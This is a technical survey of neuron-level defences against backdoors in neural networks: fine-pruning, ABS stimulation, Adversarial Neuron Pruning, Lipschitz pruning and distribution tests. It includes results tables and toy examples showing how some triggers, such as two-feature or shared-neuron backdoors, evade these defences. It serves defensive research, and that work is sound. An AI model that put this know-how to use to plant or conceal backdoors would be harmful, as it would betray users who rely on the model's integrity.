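Liu and colleagues did not explain why fine-tuning alone removed the ordinary face backdoor, which conflicts with their account of why fine-tuning fails. Their pruning experiment rules out one easy explanation, that this backdoor never depended on quiet neurons, because deleting the quietest neurons also reduced its success rate to 0%. The explanations that follow are inferences.

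The trigger neurons may not have been strictly silent. Liu and colleagues described the gradients of backdoor neurons as only "close to 0". Small gradients can add up over many steps, and the researchers fine-tuned until convergence. But they did the same with the speech and traffic-sign networks, where the backdoors partly or mostly survived, so the face network's trigger neurons would have to have been noticeably more active on clean data than those in the other two networks.

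The trigger neurons may instead have stayed the same while the rest of the network changed. The sunglasses pass through two convolutional layers before they affect the layer that Liu and colleagues pruned. Neurons in those earlier layers that respond to dark patches or curved edges probably help with ordinary faces too, so fine-tuning on clean data can alter them. Suppose t in the original trigger-pixel network were the output of such a neuron, and fine-tuning halved its response to the trigger from 1 to 0.5. Then 2t − 1 would be 0, and the trigger neuron would no longer fire even though its own weights had not changed. Later layers could also have changed in a way that outweighed the trigger neurons' signal.

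The outcome may also depend on how far fine-tuning moves the weights. *BAN* (2024) gives the same explanation as the 2018 work, that clean fine-tuning fails because clean data does not activate the backdoor. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) suggests instead that fine-tuning makes only minor changes because a backdoored model already fits clean data well. In the gradient g × h for a neuron's outgoing weight, h is near zero under the first explanation and g is near zero under the second. The second applies to neurons that are active on clean data as well as silent ones, which might help explain why a shared-neuron backdoor can survive.

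*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) describes fine-tuning networks with four kinds of backdoor on all the available clean data and tracking the loss from the old weights to the new ones. The loss on clean inputs fell, but the networks stayed in a region where the backdoor still worked. Moving the weights further from their starting point helped to remove it. So the 2018 face result would make more sense if fine-tuning had moved that network unusually far, perhaps because of a high learning rate.

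A later experiment with another sunglasses backdoor partly supports this. In *NNoculation*, Veldanda, Liu and colleagues (2020) retrained the network on clean images and noisy copies of them, at a deliberately high learning rate. The team included all three researchers who wrote the 2018 paper. The attack success rate fell from 99.98% to 35.22%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 97.89% to 94.18%. The 2018 network lost its backdoor completely without a similar drop in clean accuracy, so a high learning rate may not fully explain that result.

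*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor when the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point. The theorem doesn't apply to strictly silent neurons, the case that makes the face result puzzling, even though it seems to predict that result. Changing a strictly silent neuron's outgoing weights doesn't change the clean loss, so the loss isn't strongly convex.

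To separate some of these explanations, a researcher could freeze the weights of the neurons that are dormant on clean data and fine-tune everything else. If the sunglasses still stopped triggering the backdoor, the change must have happened elsewhere in the network.

The zero shows only that the network no longer took people in the sunglasses for the target person. It may still have misidentified them, since a network that mistook every wearer for a random person other than the target would also score zero.

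The good result on faces also did not carry over to every network with a sunglasses trigger. When Veldanda and Garg fine-pruned their network, the backdoor still worked 95.97% of the time. *NNoculation* reports 30.12% for what is probably the same network, since its clean accuracy and attack success rate before the repair are identical. The main difference may be how much accuracy the defender gave up. Clean accuracy after fine-pruning was 97.18% in the first test and 91.40% in the second. Similarly, the Post-it backdoor on German signs barely weakened in the first test, at a clean accuracy of 94.58%, but its attack success rate fell to 24.12% in the second, at 92.25%. An attack success rate after fine-pruning is therefore hard to interpret without the clean accuracy.

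Veldanda and colleagues left pruning out of their own defence. In several networks whose trigger neurons also fired on clean inputs, pruning had greatly reduced accuracy, and retraining could not restore it.

### Limits and later attacks

Liu and colleagues acknowledged testing only convolutional networks with ReLU neurons, and could not be sure that fine-pruning would work on others, such as the recurrent networks then common in language processing. They also offered no guarantee against a better attack. Fine-tuning starts from the attacker's weights, and an attacker might find weights from which clean training settles into a nearby solution that still contains the backdoor. As a stronger defence, they suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. With enough noise, this amounts to training from scratch, which would erase the backdoor, but they left open how much noise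 is necessary.

*CatBack* (2025) describes a later attack that mostly survived both stages of fine-pruning. The attack targets transformers that classify rows of a table. Transformers are also the type of network behind current language models. The defence pruned up to 90% of the neurons in the feed-forward layers and then fine-tuned for five passes through the data. It removed the backdoor from one of the two transformer designs on small datasets with two classes. It failed on a large two-class dataset, and on a dataset with more classes it reduced clean accuracy without disabling the backdoor. The proposed explanation is that harder tasks use more of the neurons, which would leave fewer that the defender can safely remove.

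Researchers have often tested newer attacks against the pruning stage alone. In *Marksman Backdoor*, Doan, Lao and Li (2022) built image classifiers that let an attacker choose any target class at the moment of use. The attack success rate fell considerably less than clean accuracy, whatever share of the dormant neurons they pruned. This resembles the result for the face network with decoys, though the cause may have been different.

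In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) tested pruning on spiking networks, whose neurons send brief pulses instead of continuous values. The trigger is a change in the timing of events in a recording. They ranked neurons by firing rate and pruned until clean accuracy had dropped by 4 points, much as Liu and colleagues had done. The attack success rate did not change in three of the six combinations of network and dataset. In the other three, the average drop was at most 28 points, and the two largest drops varied widely between training runs.

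Riaño and colleagues explain this by noting that their attacker changes only the training data, not the weights, so the network has to learn the trigger with neurons that clean samples already use. Restricting the attacker to training data cannot be a sufficient explanation, because Gu and colleagues also planted their backdoors that way, and trigger-only neurons did seem to appear. But if the explanation is right for these spiking networks, ordinary training can produce a shared-neuron backdoor even when the attacker isn't trying to defeat pruning.

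## Finding backdoor neurons by forcing neurons to fire, 2019 to 2021

The ranking Liu and colleagues used in 2018 cannot distinguish a silent trigger neuron from a dead one, because the two differ only in what would happen if they fired. An auditor can test this without the trigger by replacing the neuron's output with another number and running the rest of the network.

In the trigger-pixel network, the score is (1 − 2x) + v·h, and h is zero on every clean picture. If the auditor sets h to 1, the harmless version (v = 0) gives the same scores, but the backdoored version (v = −5) assigns every picture to class B. Any value of h above 0.2 has this effect.

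### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Yingqi Liu (not the Kang Liu of fine-pruning), Lee and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a scanner called *ABS*, or Artificial Brain Stimulation. They named it after the practice of applying electric current to a living brain and watching the effect. The auditor needs the network and one clean image per class. The scanner runs an image through the network, records every neuron's output, and then varies one neuron while holding the others in its layer at their recorded values. This gives a curve for each class showing how the class's score depends on that neuron's output.

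In a ReLU network, these curves are made of straight segments, so a program can calculate them exactly. But the number of segments can grow exponentially with the number of layers, and the exact calculation took hours on a large network. Liu, Lee and colleagues sampled points on the curves instead, adding more wherever a curve bent.

One image per class can be enough under the assumption that the trigger works on any picture. If a neuron carries the response to such a trigger, forcing its activation into the right range should move every picture to the target class. An ordinary neuron usually has a strong effect on only some pictures, or raises the scores of several classes that share a feature. For each neuron, the scanner therefore finds the smallest rise in each class's score across images of other classes. It then ranks neurons by the gap between the largest and second-largest of these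 rises.

Forcing a neuron can also set it to a value that no input would produce. In a backdoored digit classifier, Liu, Lee and colleagues found an ordinary neuron and a backdoor neuron with similar curves. No image, with or without the trigger, raised the ordinary neuron above 1.8, and it had no unusual effect at values that low. A triggered image raised the backdoor neuron to 10.4.

For each of the ten highest-ranked neurons, the scanner's second stage searches for a small pattern that raises the neuron's output when added to clean images, while changing the other neurons in the layer as little as possible. It then adds the pattern to other clean images and measures what share of them the model reclassifies into the same class. A high share suggests a backdoor, and the pattern is a guess at the trigger. Because the search only covers patterns that raise a neuron's output, it might miss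 a trigger that works by suppressing a neuron.

### Detection results and deer antlers

Liu, Lee and colleagues tested the scanner on 177 backdoored and 144 clean networks. For most of the backdoored networks, the reconstructed pattern changed the classification of 100% of the test images. The lowest rate was 77%, for the 2017 traffic-sign detector whose trigger was a bomb sticker. The rate was 97% for the detector with the yellow square trigger, 98% for the one with the flower, and 5% for a clean detector.

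The gap was narrower on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Some clean networks reached 80%, while the lowest score for a backdoored network was 90%. For two of the high-scoring clean networks, the reconstructed patterns looked like antlers and made the networks label other pictures as deer. Most deer in the dataset have antlers, so these networks had apparently learned to rely heavily on them. A neuron in a clean network can therefore behave much like a backdoor neuron.

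The researchers also compared their scanner with Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small trigger for each class without examining individual neurons. With one image per class, they reported that Neural Cleanse detected 7% to 27% of the CIFAR-10 networks with pixel triggers, against 98% to 100% for their own method. The comparison is only rough because the figures for their method are the average share of images that the reconstructed patterns moved, not the share of networks that the scanner flagged.

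They also tried to defeat the scanner by training networks to even out activity within a layer, or to keep activity on triggered images close to activity on clean ones. The scanner still detected all of these networks, but it had to examine the top 40 neurons instead of the top 10.

### A trigger that needs two features

As Liu, Lee and colleagues acknowledged, all of this assumes that raising a single neuron's activation is enough to produce the attacker's answer. Veldanda and Garg tested the assumption in 2020 with a CIFAR-10 network whose backdoor responds only when a picture contains both a yellow triangle and a red square. The attack succeeded 99.9% of the time, and the scanner failed to detect the backdoor. After fine-pruning, the attack still succeeded 99.62% of the time.

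A variation on the toy network shows how this could happen. Suppose it has two trigger pixels, each with its own neuron like the original one, and that

score = (1 − 2x) − 0.6h₁ − 0.6h₂.

Lighting both pixels moves every picture to class B, while lighting one moves only those with x between 0.2 and 0.5. An auditor could still move every picture by forcing h₁ up to 2, but no picture can raise h₁ above 1, so the second stage would fail to confirm the suspicion. To reconstruct the full trigger, the search would have to light the second pixel too, which it penalises because this changes h₂.

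In a deeper network, a later neuron might combine the two features, and forcing that neuron alone to fire should then be enough. Veldanda and Garg did not report which neurons responded to their trigger, so it is unclear whether the scanner missed them or found one and could not reconstruct the pattern. Of their networks, they could run the scanner only on this one, because the scanner's developers had released it as a program for a single architecture and dataset.

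Liu, Lee and colleagues had suggested stimulating several neurons together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has 4,810 neurons by one count, which makes about 11.6 million pairs.

### Perturbing every neuron at once

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, avoided this search by changing all the neurons together and using gradients to choose the changes. They multiply each neuron's incoming weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, so that its output becomes

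h = σ((1 + δ)(w·a) + (1 + ξ)b),

where σ is the neuron's fixed function, such as the ReLU. Each neuron has its own δ and ξ, and all of them must lie between −ε and ε, where ε is the budget. Within that budget, the method looks for the changes that do the most damage on clean images:

maximise L((1 + δ)w, (1 + ξ)b) over all δ and ξ in [−ε, ε],

where L is the loss on clean images with their correct labels.

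Wu and Wang tried this on three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one clean and two with backdoors. At the same budget, the backdoored networks always made more errors than the clean one. They assigned most of the images they misclassified to the attacker's target class, although no image contained a trigger. The clean network's errors tended towards a different class.

Class imbalance could also have caused this drift. The poisoned training data for one backdoored network had 7,250 images labelled as the target class and 4,750 for each of the others, so the network might have learned to favour the larger class. To test this, Wu and Wang trained a clean network on equally unbalanced data. It made about as many errors as the original clean network and predicted the target class far less often than the backdoored network did. Another backdoored network, trained on balanced classes, also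 drifted to its target class.

### Why a quiet neuron can be sensitive

Wu and Wang attribute this sensitivity to backdoor neurons being dormant on clean images, where their output is close to zero. Certain changes to a backdoor neuron's weights and bias can make it fire on these images, and the network then behaves as if the trigger were present.

This probably also explains why the errors go to the target class. A trigger has to outweigh everything else in the picture, so a backdoor neuron's outgoing connections must strongly favour the target. Making the neuron fire raises the loss on pictures from every other class, and the maximisation selects changes that raise the loss.

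But some silent neurons are easier to wake than others. If a neuron's total on a given input is z = w·a + b, the largest total that changes to its own weights and bias can produce is

z + ε(|w·a| + |b|).

A silent neuron can therefore fire only if z is close enough to zero relative to its two terms, w·a and b. The trigger-pixel neuron does not meet this condition. On clean pictures w·a is 0 and b is −1, so with ε = 0.4 the total rises only to −0.6 and the neuron stays silent. Any neuron whose w·a and b are both negative also stays silent if ε is below 1. In Wu and Wang's main example both terms are positive, so in a ReLU network the neuron already fires a little.

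A neuron is much more sensitive to changes in its weights and bias when two large terms nearly cancel. Suppose the trigger neuron also receives a signal of 0.8 from every clean picture, so that h = max(0, 2t + 0.8 − 1) and the total on clean pictures is −0.2. Raising the weights by 40% and shrinking the bias by 40% changes that total to 1.12 − 0.6 = 0.52. With v = −5, this lowers the score of every clean picture by 2.6, which moves them all to class B.

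Changes elsewhere in the network can help too, because perturbing earlier neurons alters the signals that reach later ones.

### The adaptation to batch normalisation

Networks such as ResNet-18 also use batch normalisation, which rescales a neuron's total to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across a batch of images. It then multiplies the result by a trained scale γ and adds a trained shift β. The normalisation cancels any perturbation that multiplies a neuron's weights and bias by the same factor, so Wu and Wang perturb γ and β instead. They apply the pruning masks described below in a similar way.

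This version can activate some neurons that would otherwise stay silent on almost all images. For example, a neuron with γ = 1 and β = −3 fires only when its normalised total exceeds 3, which happens on about one image in 740 if the totals follow a bell curve. Raising γ by 40% and shrinking the magnitude of β by 40% lowers the threshold to about 1.29, so the neuron fires on about one image in ten.

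### Learning which neurons to remove

To repair a network, Wu and Wang give each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its incoming weights. They then look for the masks that minimise

α·L(m·w, b) + (1 − α)·max L((m + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b),

where the maximum is over all δ and ξ within the budget. The first term keeps the network accurate on clean images, and the second makes it hard to disrupt. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance.

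If a neuron is silent on clean images, lowering its mask usually leaves the first term unchanged, so the second term determines whether the mask falls. It falls if firing the neuron would cause many errors. The first term works against lowering the mask of a neuron that is needed for clean images.

All masks start at 1. In each round, the method picks random perturbations, takes one gradient step to make them more damaging, and adjusts the masks to reduce the combined loss. Wu and Wang used α = 0.2 and ε = 0.4 for 2,000 rounds. They then pruned every neuron whose mask was below 0.2 and set the other masks back to 1. The method keeps the biases of pruned neurons and does no fine-tuning afterwards.

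The cut-off can matter. In the example with the 0.8 signal, the perturbations can no longer make the neuron fire once its mask falls to 0.35, so the second term stops lowering the mask. A cut-off of 0.4 would remove the neuron, but 0.2 would not. Real networks are more complicated than this example, and Wu and Wang found that cut-offs between 0.2 and 0.5 worked on all four architectures they tried.

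### The comparison on 500 clean images

Wu and Wang compared their method with fine-tuning, fine-pruning and one other defence, giving each defender 500 clean CIFAR-10 images. They tested six attacks on ResNet-18. BadNets puts a small checkerboard in one corner, and Blend mixes faint random noise into the whole picture. The input-aware attack generates a different trigger for each image, and they tested two versions of it, one with a single target class and one with a different target for each original class. The clean-label attack puts checkerboards in all four corners, and the sixth attack adds a wave pattern. These last two attacks poison only training images that already belong to the target class.

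Each cell below shows clean accuracy, then attack success rate, as percentages averaged over five runs. The fine-tuning column shows results for the higher of two learning rates.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Adversarial Neuron Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.73 / 99.97 | 87.23 / 2.95 | 92.18 / 5.34 | 90.20 / 0.45 |
| Blend | 94.82 / 100 | 88.98 / 10.20 | 92.40 / 65.39 | 93.44 / 0.46 |
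| Input-aware, one target | 93.89 / 98.49 | 84.85 / 1.70 | 91.57 / 20.73 | 92.62 / 0.88 |
| Input-aware, many targets | 94.10 / 92.88 | 83.77 / 1.83 | 92.28 / 32.36 | 92.79 / 0.86 |
| Clean-label | 93.78 / 99.94 | 88.25 / 1.17 | 91.91 / 3.40 | 92.67 / 3.98 |
| Wave pattern | 93.64 / 94.26 | 88.63 / 0.39 | 91.64 / 0.32 | 93.40 / 0.28 |

On average, Adversarial Neuron Pruning lowered the attack success rate by 96.44 points, fine-tuning by 94.55 and fine-pruning by 76.33. But fine-tuning also lowered clean accuracy by 7.04 points, compared with 1.47 for Adversarial Neuron Pruning and 2.00 for fine-pruning.

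Fine-pruning's poor result on Blend, a 65.39% attack success rate, depended heavily on the amount of data. With 5,000 clean images, fine-pruning reduced the rate to 0.38%, slightly better than the 2.13% of Adversarial Neuron Pruning. With that many images, the two methods removed backdoors about equally well across the six attacks, but fine-pruning left clean accuracy between 85% and 88%, compared with 93% to 94% for Adversarial Neuron Pruning. With only 50 images, fine-pruning left Blend's success rate at 99.95%, while Adversarial Neuron Pruning reduced it to 5.70% on average.

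Fine-pruning removed neurons only from the last convolutional layer, while Adversarial Neuron Pruning could remove them from any layer, so the table alone cannot show that perturbation finds backdoor neurons better than low activity does. A separate test on BadNets gives more direct evidence. When Wu and Wang trained the masks without perturbations, no mask came close to zero. Pruning more than 5% of the neurons, starting with the lowest masks, still removed the backdoor, but clean accuracy dropped sharply, whereas it stayed high when they trained the masks with perturbations.

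The method also removed few neurons. Against the Blend attack, it pruned 233 of the 4,810 neurons, or about 5%. In a small digit classifier with 560 neurons, removing two from the second convolutional layer cut the attack success rate from 99.99% to 0.43%, while clean accuracy fell only from 99.34% to 99.04%.

A neuron can be sensitive to perturbation without being involved in a backdoor. When Wu and Wang used ten gradient steps per round instead of one, at the same budget, the method pruned 296 neurons but left the Blend attack with a 31.34% success rate. They suggest that stronger perturbations make too many neurons look suspicious.

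### What the method needs from clean data

Clean images show which neurons ordinary accuracy depends on, and they also supply the signals that the perturbations amplify. Because the perturbations multiply signals, a signal that is zero on clean images stays zero. In the earlier toy network, the trigger makes a shared neuron, h = max(0, x + 2t), fire more strongly. On clean images t is 0, so under any perturbation this neuron behaves like a harmless one that computes max(0, x), and the method cannot distinguish them. Pruning the neuron would also ruin the classifier. The method therefore works only if the backdoor depends on neurons that the perturbations can activate and that the network can lose without much harm to its ordinary accuracy.

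A very small sample can also hide the drift towards the target class. Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, repeated the perturbation test on a BadNets network and saw the drift when they had plenty of clean images. With ten images, the predictions spread fairly evenly over the classes. Pruning then left an attack success rate of 32.83% (complete removal would give about 10% on their measure) and cut clean accuracy from 87.83% to 60.35%. Other researchers later looked for backdoor neurons without running any images through the network.

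Chai and Chen also found that the method was poorly suited to small networks. With 5,000 clean images, it removed the BadNets backdoor from a small VGG network, but clean accuracy fell from 85.98% to 77.34%. They attribute this to small networks having fewer neurons to spare, so that pruning one discards information needed to classify clean images. They were proposing a rival method that weakens individual weights instead.

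Finally, the defender has to choose a cut-off without knowing the attack success rate. Wu and Wang suggested tuning the settings on a known attack and reusing them. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, point out that BackdoorBench, a public benchmark of attacks and defences, instead sets this method's cut-off by measuring attack success on the test set. When they chose the cut-off without that information, the method's accuracy loss on a network with no working backdoor rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points. In separate runs, they limited the loss of clean accuracy to two points, and the method then pruned too little, removing the BadNets backdoor from only 3 of 14 networks.

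## Finding backdoor neurons from weights and stored statistics, 2022

Adversarial Neuron Pruning can only amplify signals that the defender's clean images already produce, so it can miss a neuron that none of those images bring close to firing. But the defender can still read that neuron's weights, and many image classifiers store averages recorded during training. In 2022, one research group published a method that uses the weights and another that uses the stored averages.

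In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) argued that the neurons that detect a backdoor's trigger must be unusually sensitive to small changes, because a backdoor turns a small change in a picture into a large change in the answer. A neuron's weights limit how sensitive it can be, so a program can look for such neurons without running any images.

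### A limit on sensitivity

The Lipschitz constant of a function g is the smallest number L for which

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L × |x − x′|

for every pair of inputs x and x′. The bars denote length, the square root of the sum of squares. For a neuron's total, z = w·a + b, the constant is the length of w. If the weights are 3 and 4, the length is 5, and moving the inputs by a distance of 1 changes the total by at most 5. The bias cancels in the subtraction, and a ReLU never enlarges a difference.

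In a deeper layer, the earlier layers may already have stretched the change before it reaches the neuron. The most that layer i can stretch a change is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, σ(Wᵢ). For neuron k in layer l, this gives

Lₖ ≤ |wₖ| × σ(W₁) × σ(W₂) × … × σ(Wₗ₋₁).

Neurons in the same layer share every factor except the first, so a defender can compare them using only each neuron's incoming weights.

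After training, batch normalisation rescales each neuron's total using a stored mean m and standard deviation s instead of the current batch's. In this step, only s and the trained scale γ affect the neuron's sensitivity, so Zheng and colleagues multiply its weights by γ/s before measuring them.

In a convolutional layer, a neuron's weights form a stack of small filters, one per input channel. The neuron's exact Lipschitz constant, the most it can amplify a change in its input, is slow to calculate, so the method arranges the weights as a matrix with one row per input channel and uses the matrix's spectral norm. This norm can underestimate the constant. For a single three-by-three filter of ones, the norm is 3, but on a large, evenly lit picture the filter multiplies changes in brightness by 9. The norm is therefore a score for ranking neurons and doesn't guarantee a limit on how much they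 amplify changes.

### The pruning rule

Channel Lipschitz pruning removes every neuron whose score exceeds

(layer mean) + u × (layer standard deviation).

Zheng and colleagues set u to 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes.

Suppose a layer has 20 neurons. Nine have a score of 0.8 and ten have a score of 1.2. The last neuron has incoming weights of 0.6 and 0.8, which have a length of 1. Its γ is 1.5 and its s is 0.3, so its score is 1 × 1.5/0.3 = 5. The mean score is 1.21 and the standard deviation is 0.89. With u = 3 the threshold is 3.88, so the method prunes the last neuron.

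Suppose one of the neurons with a score of 1.2 had a score of 5 instead. The mean would rise to 1.40 and the standard deviation to 1.21, giving a threshold of 5.04, so the method would prune neither of the two strong neurons. More generally, at most a tenth of any set of numbers can lie three standard deviations or more above the mean, so with u = 3 the method cannot remove more than a tenth of a layer. If a backdoor uses more neurons than that, some of them will remain.

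The rule also sets its threshold relative to the scores of other neurons, so it can remove neurons from a network that has no backdoor. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about six of the 4,810 neurons in a clean ResNet-18 would exceed the threshold. The method can therefore be used to repair a suspect network but not to test whether it has a backdoor.

### Trigger-activated change

To check that high scores pointed to the right neurons, Zheng and colleagues defined a neuron's trigger-activated change, or TAC:

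TACₖ = (1/N) × Σ |Fₖ(x) − Fₖ(δ(x))|.

The sum runs over N test images, δ(x) is image x with the trigger added, and Fₖ is the neuron's value before the ReLU. In a convolutional layer this value is a map, and the bars denote the length of the difference between two maps. TAC compares each image with its own triggered copy and adds up the sizes of the changes, so a rise on some images can't cancel a fall on others. That could happen in the 2017 difference map, which subtracted one average from another.

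The trigger-pixel neuron's total goes from −1 to 1 when the pixel lights up, so its TAC is 2. A neuron with a total of 2t − 10 also has a TAC of 2, but it never fires. A high TAC therefore shows that the trigger changes a neuron's total, but not that the neuron contributes to the backdoor.

Calculating TAC requires the trigger, which a defender doesn't have, so researchers use TAC to analyse networks they have backdoored themselves. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) calls TAC an "oracle metric" and proposes a way to estimate it without the trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) extends TAC to language models and keeps the direction of each change, so researchers can test whether two triggers shift a layer's activations in the same direction.

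Zheng and colleagues plotted TAC against the Lipschitz bound for 20 layers of a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor. They reported a strong correlation but gave no coefficient. In some layers a few neurons had an extremely high TAC, and most of these also had abnormally high bounds. In *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues pointed out that the neurons in these plots do not form two separate clusters and that most respond to the trigger to some extent.

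Some correlation is also likely in any network, because doubling a neuron's weights doubles both its bound and its response to any patch. The plots don't include a clean network or any patch other than the trigger, so they don't show how much of the correlation comes from the backdoor.

### Results without any data

Zheng and colleagues tested seven attacks on each dataset. The other defences had 500 clean images for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for Tiny ImageNet. Each cell shows average clean accuracy, then average attack success rate, in per cent.

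| Defence | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.03 / 98.72 | 63.43 / 97.47 |
| Fine-tuning | 92.47 / 36.07 | 58.91 / 55.93 |
| Fine-pruning | 90.82 / 39.29 | 58.95 / 47.21 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 92.54 / 18.23 | 60.91 / 17.62 |
| Channel Lipschitz pruning | 93.36 / 2.81 | 62.39 / 1.89 |

The method had the best averages in the table without using any data, and took under three seconds on an ordinary processor. Its lead over Adversarial Neuron Pruning on CIFAR-10 depends heavily on one attack, which makes the network label every triggered picture as the next class up. That attack still succeeded 86.22% of the time after Adversarial Neuron Pruning. Excluding that attack, the averages are 6.9% and 3.1%.

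Choosing u was hardest for the clean-label attack, where clean accuracy began to fall soon after the backdoor disappeared. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this attack leaves scores that are less extreme. The best value also depended on the architecture. It was about 9 for VGG-16, but 9 did not work for the other networks. Values between 3 and 4 generally worked in their experiments, which is useful to a defender who cannot measure attack success.

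### Two populations in one neuron

The group's other method looks at how a neuron's totals are distributed. In *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (2022), Zheng, Tang and colleagues observed that an ordinary neuron's totals roughly follow a bell curve, which hardly moves when they add the trigger to the images. In a backdoor neuron, clean and triggered images form two separate bell curves. If the attacker added the trigger to a share ρ of the training images (the poisoning rate), the neuron's totals over the training set follow the mixture

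(1 − ρ) × (clean curve) + ρ × (triggered curve).

They measured totals before the ReLU because it turns all negative values into zero. For example, the dormant trigger-pixel neuron outputs 0 on every clean picture, but its total is −1 on clean pictures and 1 on triggered ones, so the two populations can be detected.

The entropy test is for a defender who has the poisoned training set but doesn't know which images are poisoned. The defender trains a network on it, runs the images through, and rescales each neuron's totals to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The next step is to calculate the differential entropy,

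h = −∫ p(z) ln p(z) dz,

where p is the distribution of the rescaled totals. Among all distributions with the same variance, the bell curve has the highest entropy, about 1.42 for a standard deviation of 1. Two separate curves have less, so the defender prunes neurons whose entropy is several standard deviations below the layer's mean.

The second test is for a defender who has the finished network and a few clean images. During training, batch normalisation keeps running averages of each neuron's mean and variance. If some training images contained the trigger, these averages describe the mixture. The defender calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ on clean images and compares them with the stored m and s using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

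D = ln(s/σ) + (σ² + (μ − m)²) / (2s²) − 1/2.

D is zero when the two pairs of numbers match. The defender prunes neurons whose D is several standard deviations above the layer's mean.

Suppose that a neuron's totals have a mean of 0 on clean images and 10 on triggered ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. The two measures then depend on the poisoning rate as follows:

| Poisoning rate | Entropy after rescaling | Divergence D |
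|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.42 | 0 |
| 1% | 1.13 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.75 |

At 1%, both signals are much weaker, although the neuron separates clean from triggered images just as well. In real convolutional layers, the stored averages also cover every position in the image, so a patch in one corner may shift them only slightly. The entropy test avoids this problem by using each neuron's highest total anywhere in the image.

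### Results and the poisoning rate

For four attacks on CIFAR-10, the two papers report identical clean accuracy and attack success before any defence, so they probably tested the same networks. The results for all three methods are therefore comparable. Each cell again shows clean accuracy, then attack success rate.

| Attack | No defence | Lipschitz pruning | Entropy test | Batch-norm test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
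| BadNets, one target | 93.86 / 100 | 93.46 / 1.38 | 93.88 / 0.86 | 93.60 / 1.60 |
| BadNets, next class up | 94.60 / 93.89 | 93.69 / 1.06 | 94.49 / 0.61 | 94.25 / 0.72 |
| Blend | 94.17 / 99.62 | 94.07 / 1.90 | 93.67 / 2.24 | 94.17 / 2.71 |
| Input-aware | 93.87 / 97.91 | 92.78 / 9.88 | 93.17 / 0.94 | 93.15 / 0.64 |

The two papers also give very different results for fine-pruning, an older defence. For the Blend network, the attack success rate after fine-pruning is 3.24% in one paper and 90.92% in the other. At least one of these figures may be a mistake, so the newer methods' reported advantage over fine-pruning is less certain than their own results.

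Zheng and colleagues wrote that both tests brought attack success below 1% on CIFAR-10, but their table shows this for only four of seven attacks with the entropy test and two of seven with the batch-normalisation test. The highest remaining rates were 8.90% and 7.03%, respectively. On Tiny ImageNet, both tests nearly eliminated six of the seven backdoors. The exception, an attack triggered by a faint reflection, still worked 17.07% of the time after the entropy test and 23.79% after the batch-normalisation test.

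With the second test, ten clean images were enough to remove three of the CIFAR-10 backdoors, but the reflection attack required more. Removing two neurons chosen by the entropy test, or three chosen by the other test, reduced the success rate of a BadNets attack to about 5% or less.

At a 1% poisoning rate, the tests still removed the one-target BadNets backdoor, leaving success rates of 0.91% and 2.16%. The reflection attack's success rates were 24.08% and 21.22%, up from 8.90% and 6.48% at 10% poisoning. For an attack that slightly warps the picture, the entropy test left a success rate of 14.17%, compared with 2.80% at 10% poisoning, but the batch-normalisation test did slightly better than before. A low poisoning rate therefore makes detection harder for some triggers, as the calculation above suggests, but it doesn't reliably defeat the tests.

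Lipschitz pruning doesn't directly depend on the poisoning rate, since it uses no record of how often the trigger appeared. Zheng and colleagues tested rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, but the row of their table labelled 1% repeats many of the main results for 10%, so the labels are probably swapped. After pruning, every attack except the clean-label attack had a success rate of at most 6.42% in every row. Zheng and colleagues reported that the clean-label attack was hardest to remove at 1%, where about 10% of attempts still succeeded.

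*BackdoorBench* (2024) reports the opposite trend across a wider set of attacks, with attack success after Lipschitz pruning usually rising with the poisoning rate. It suggests that heavier poisoning involves more neurons, which makes it harder to remove most of them while keeping clean accuracy. The 20-neuron example has a related problem, since a second strong neuron raises the threshold enough that neither is pruned.

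### Broader comparisons

Other researchers' results vary with the range of networks they tested. *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation* (2024) reports average attack success rates across six attacks on CIFAR-10 of 2.71% after Lipschitz pruning, 2.52% after Adversarial Neuron Pruning and 60.98% after fine-pruning. These figures support the original result and suggest that removing dormant neurons is a poor defence against more advanced attacks.

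Dunnett and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 288 combinations of attack, dataset, architecture and poisoning rate. Neither Lipschitz pruning nor the batch-normalisation test improved on fine-pruning's median results. All three usually left a low attack success rate but sometimes failed badly. Lipschitz pruning also lost much more clean accuracy on the EfficientNet image classifier, and the batch-normalisation test did worse against the Blend attack than the other defences tested on it. Occasional failures raise an average more than a median, which may explain part of the disagreement with the smaller studies.

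Dunnett and colleagues concluded that the patterns behind these methods are probably specific to the settings in which researchers found them, not universal signs of a backdoor. They also criticised the batch-normalisation study for illustrating the mismatch with a single neuron. Zheng and colleagues did publish supplementary plots for several layers, measuring how much the backdoor weakened when they pruned each neuron. Both tests found the neurons most important to the backdoor but also flagged some harmless ones.

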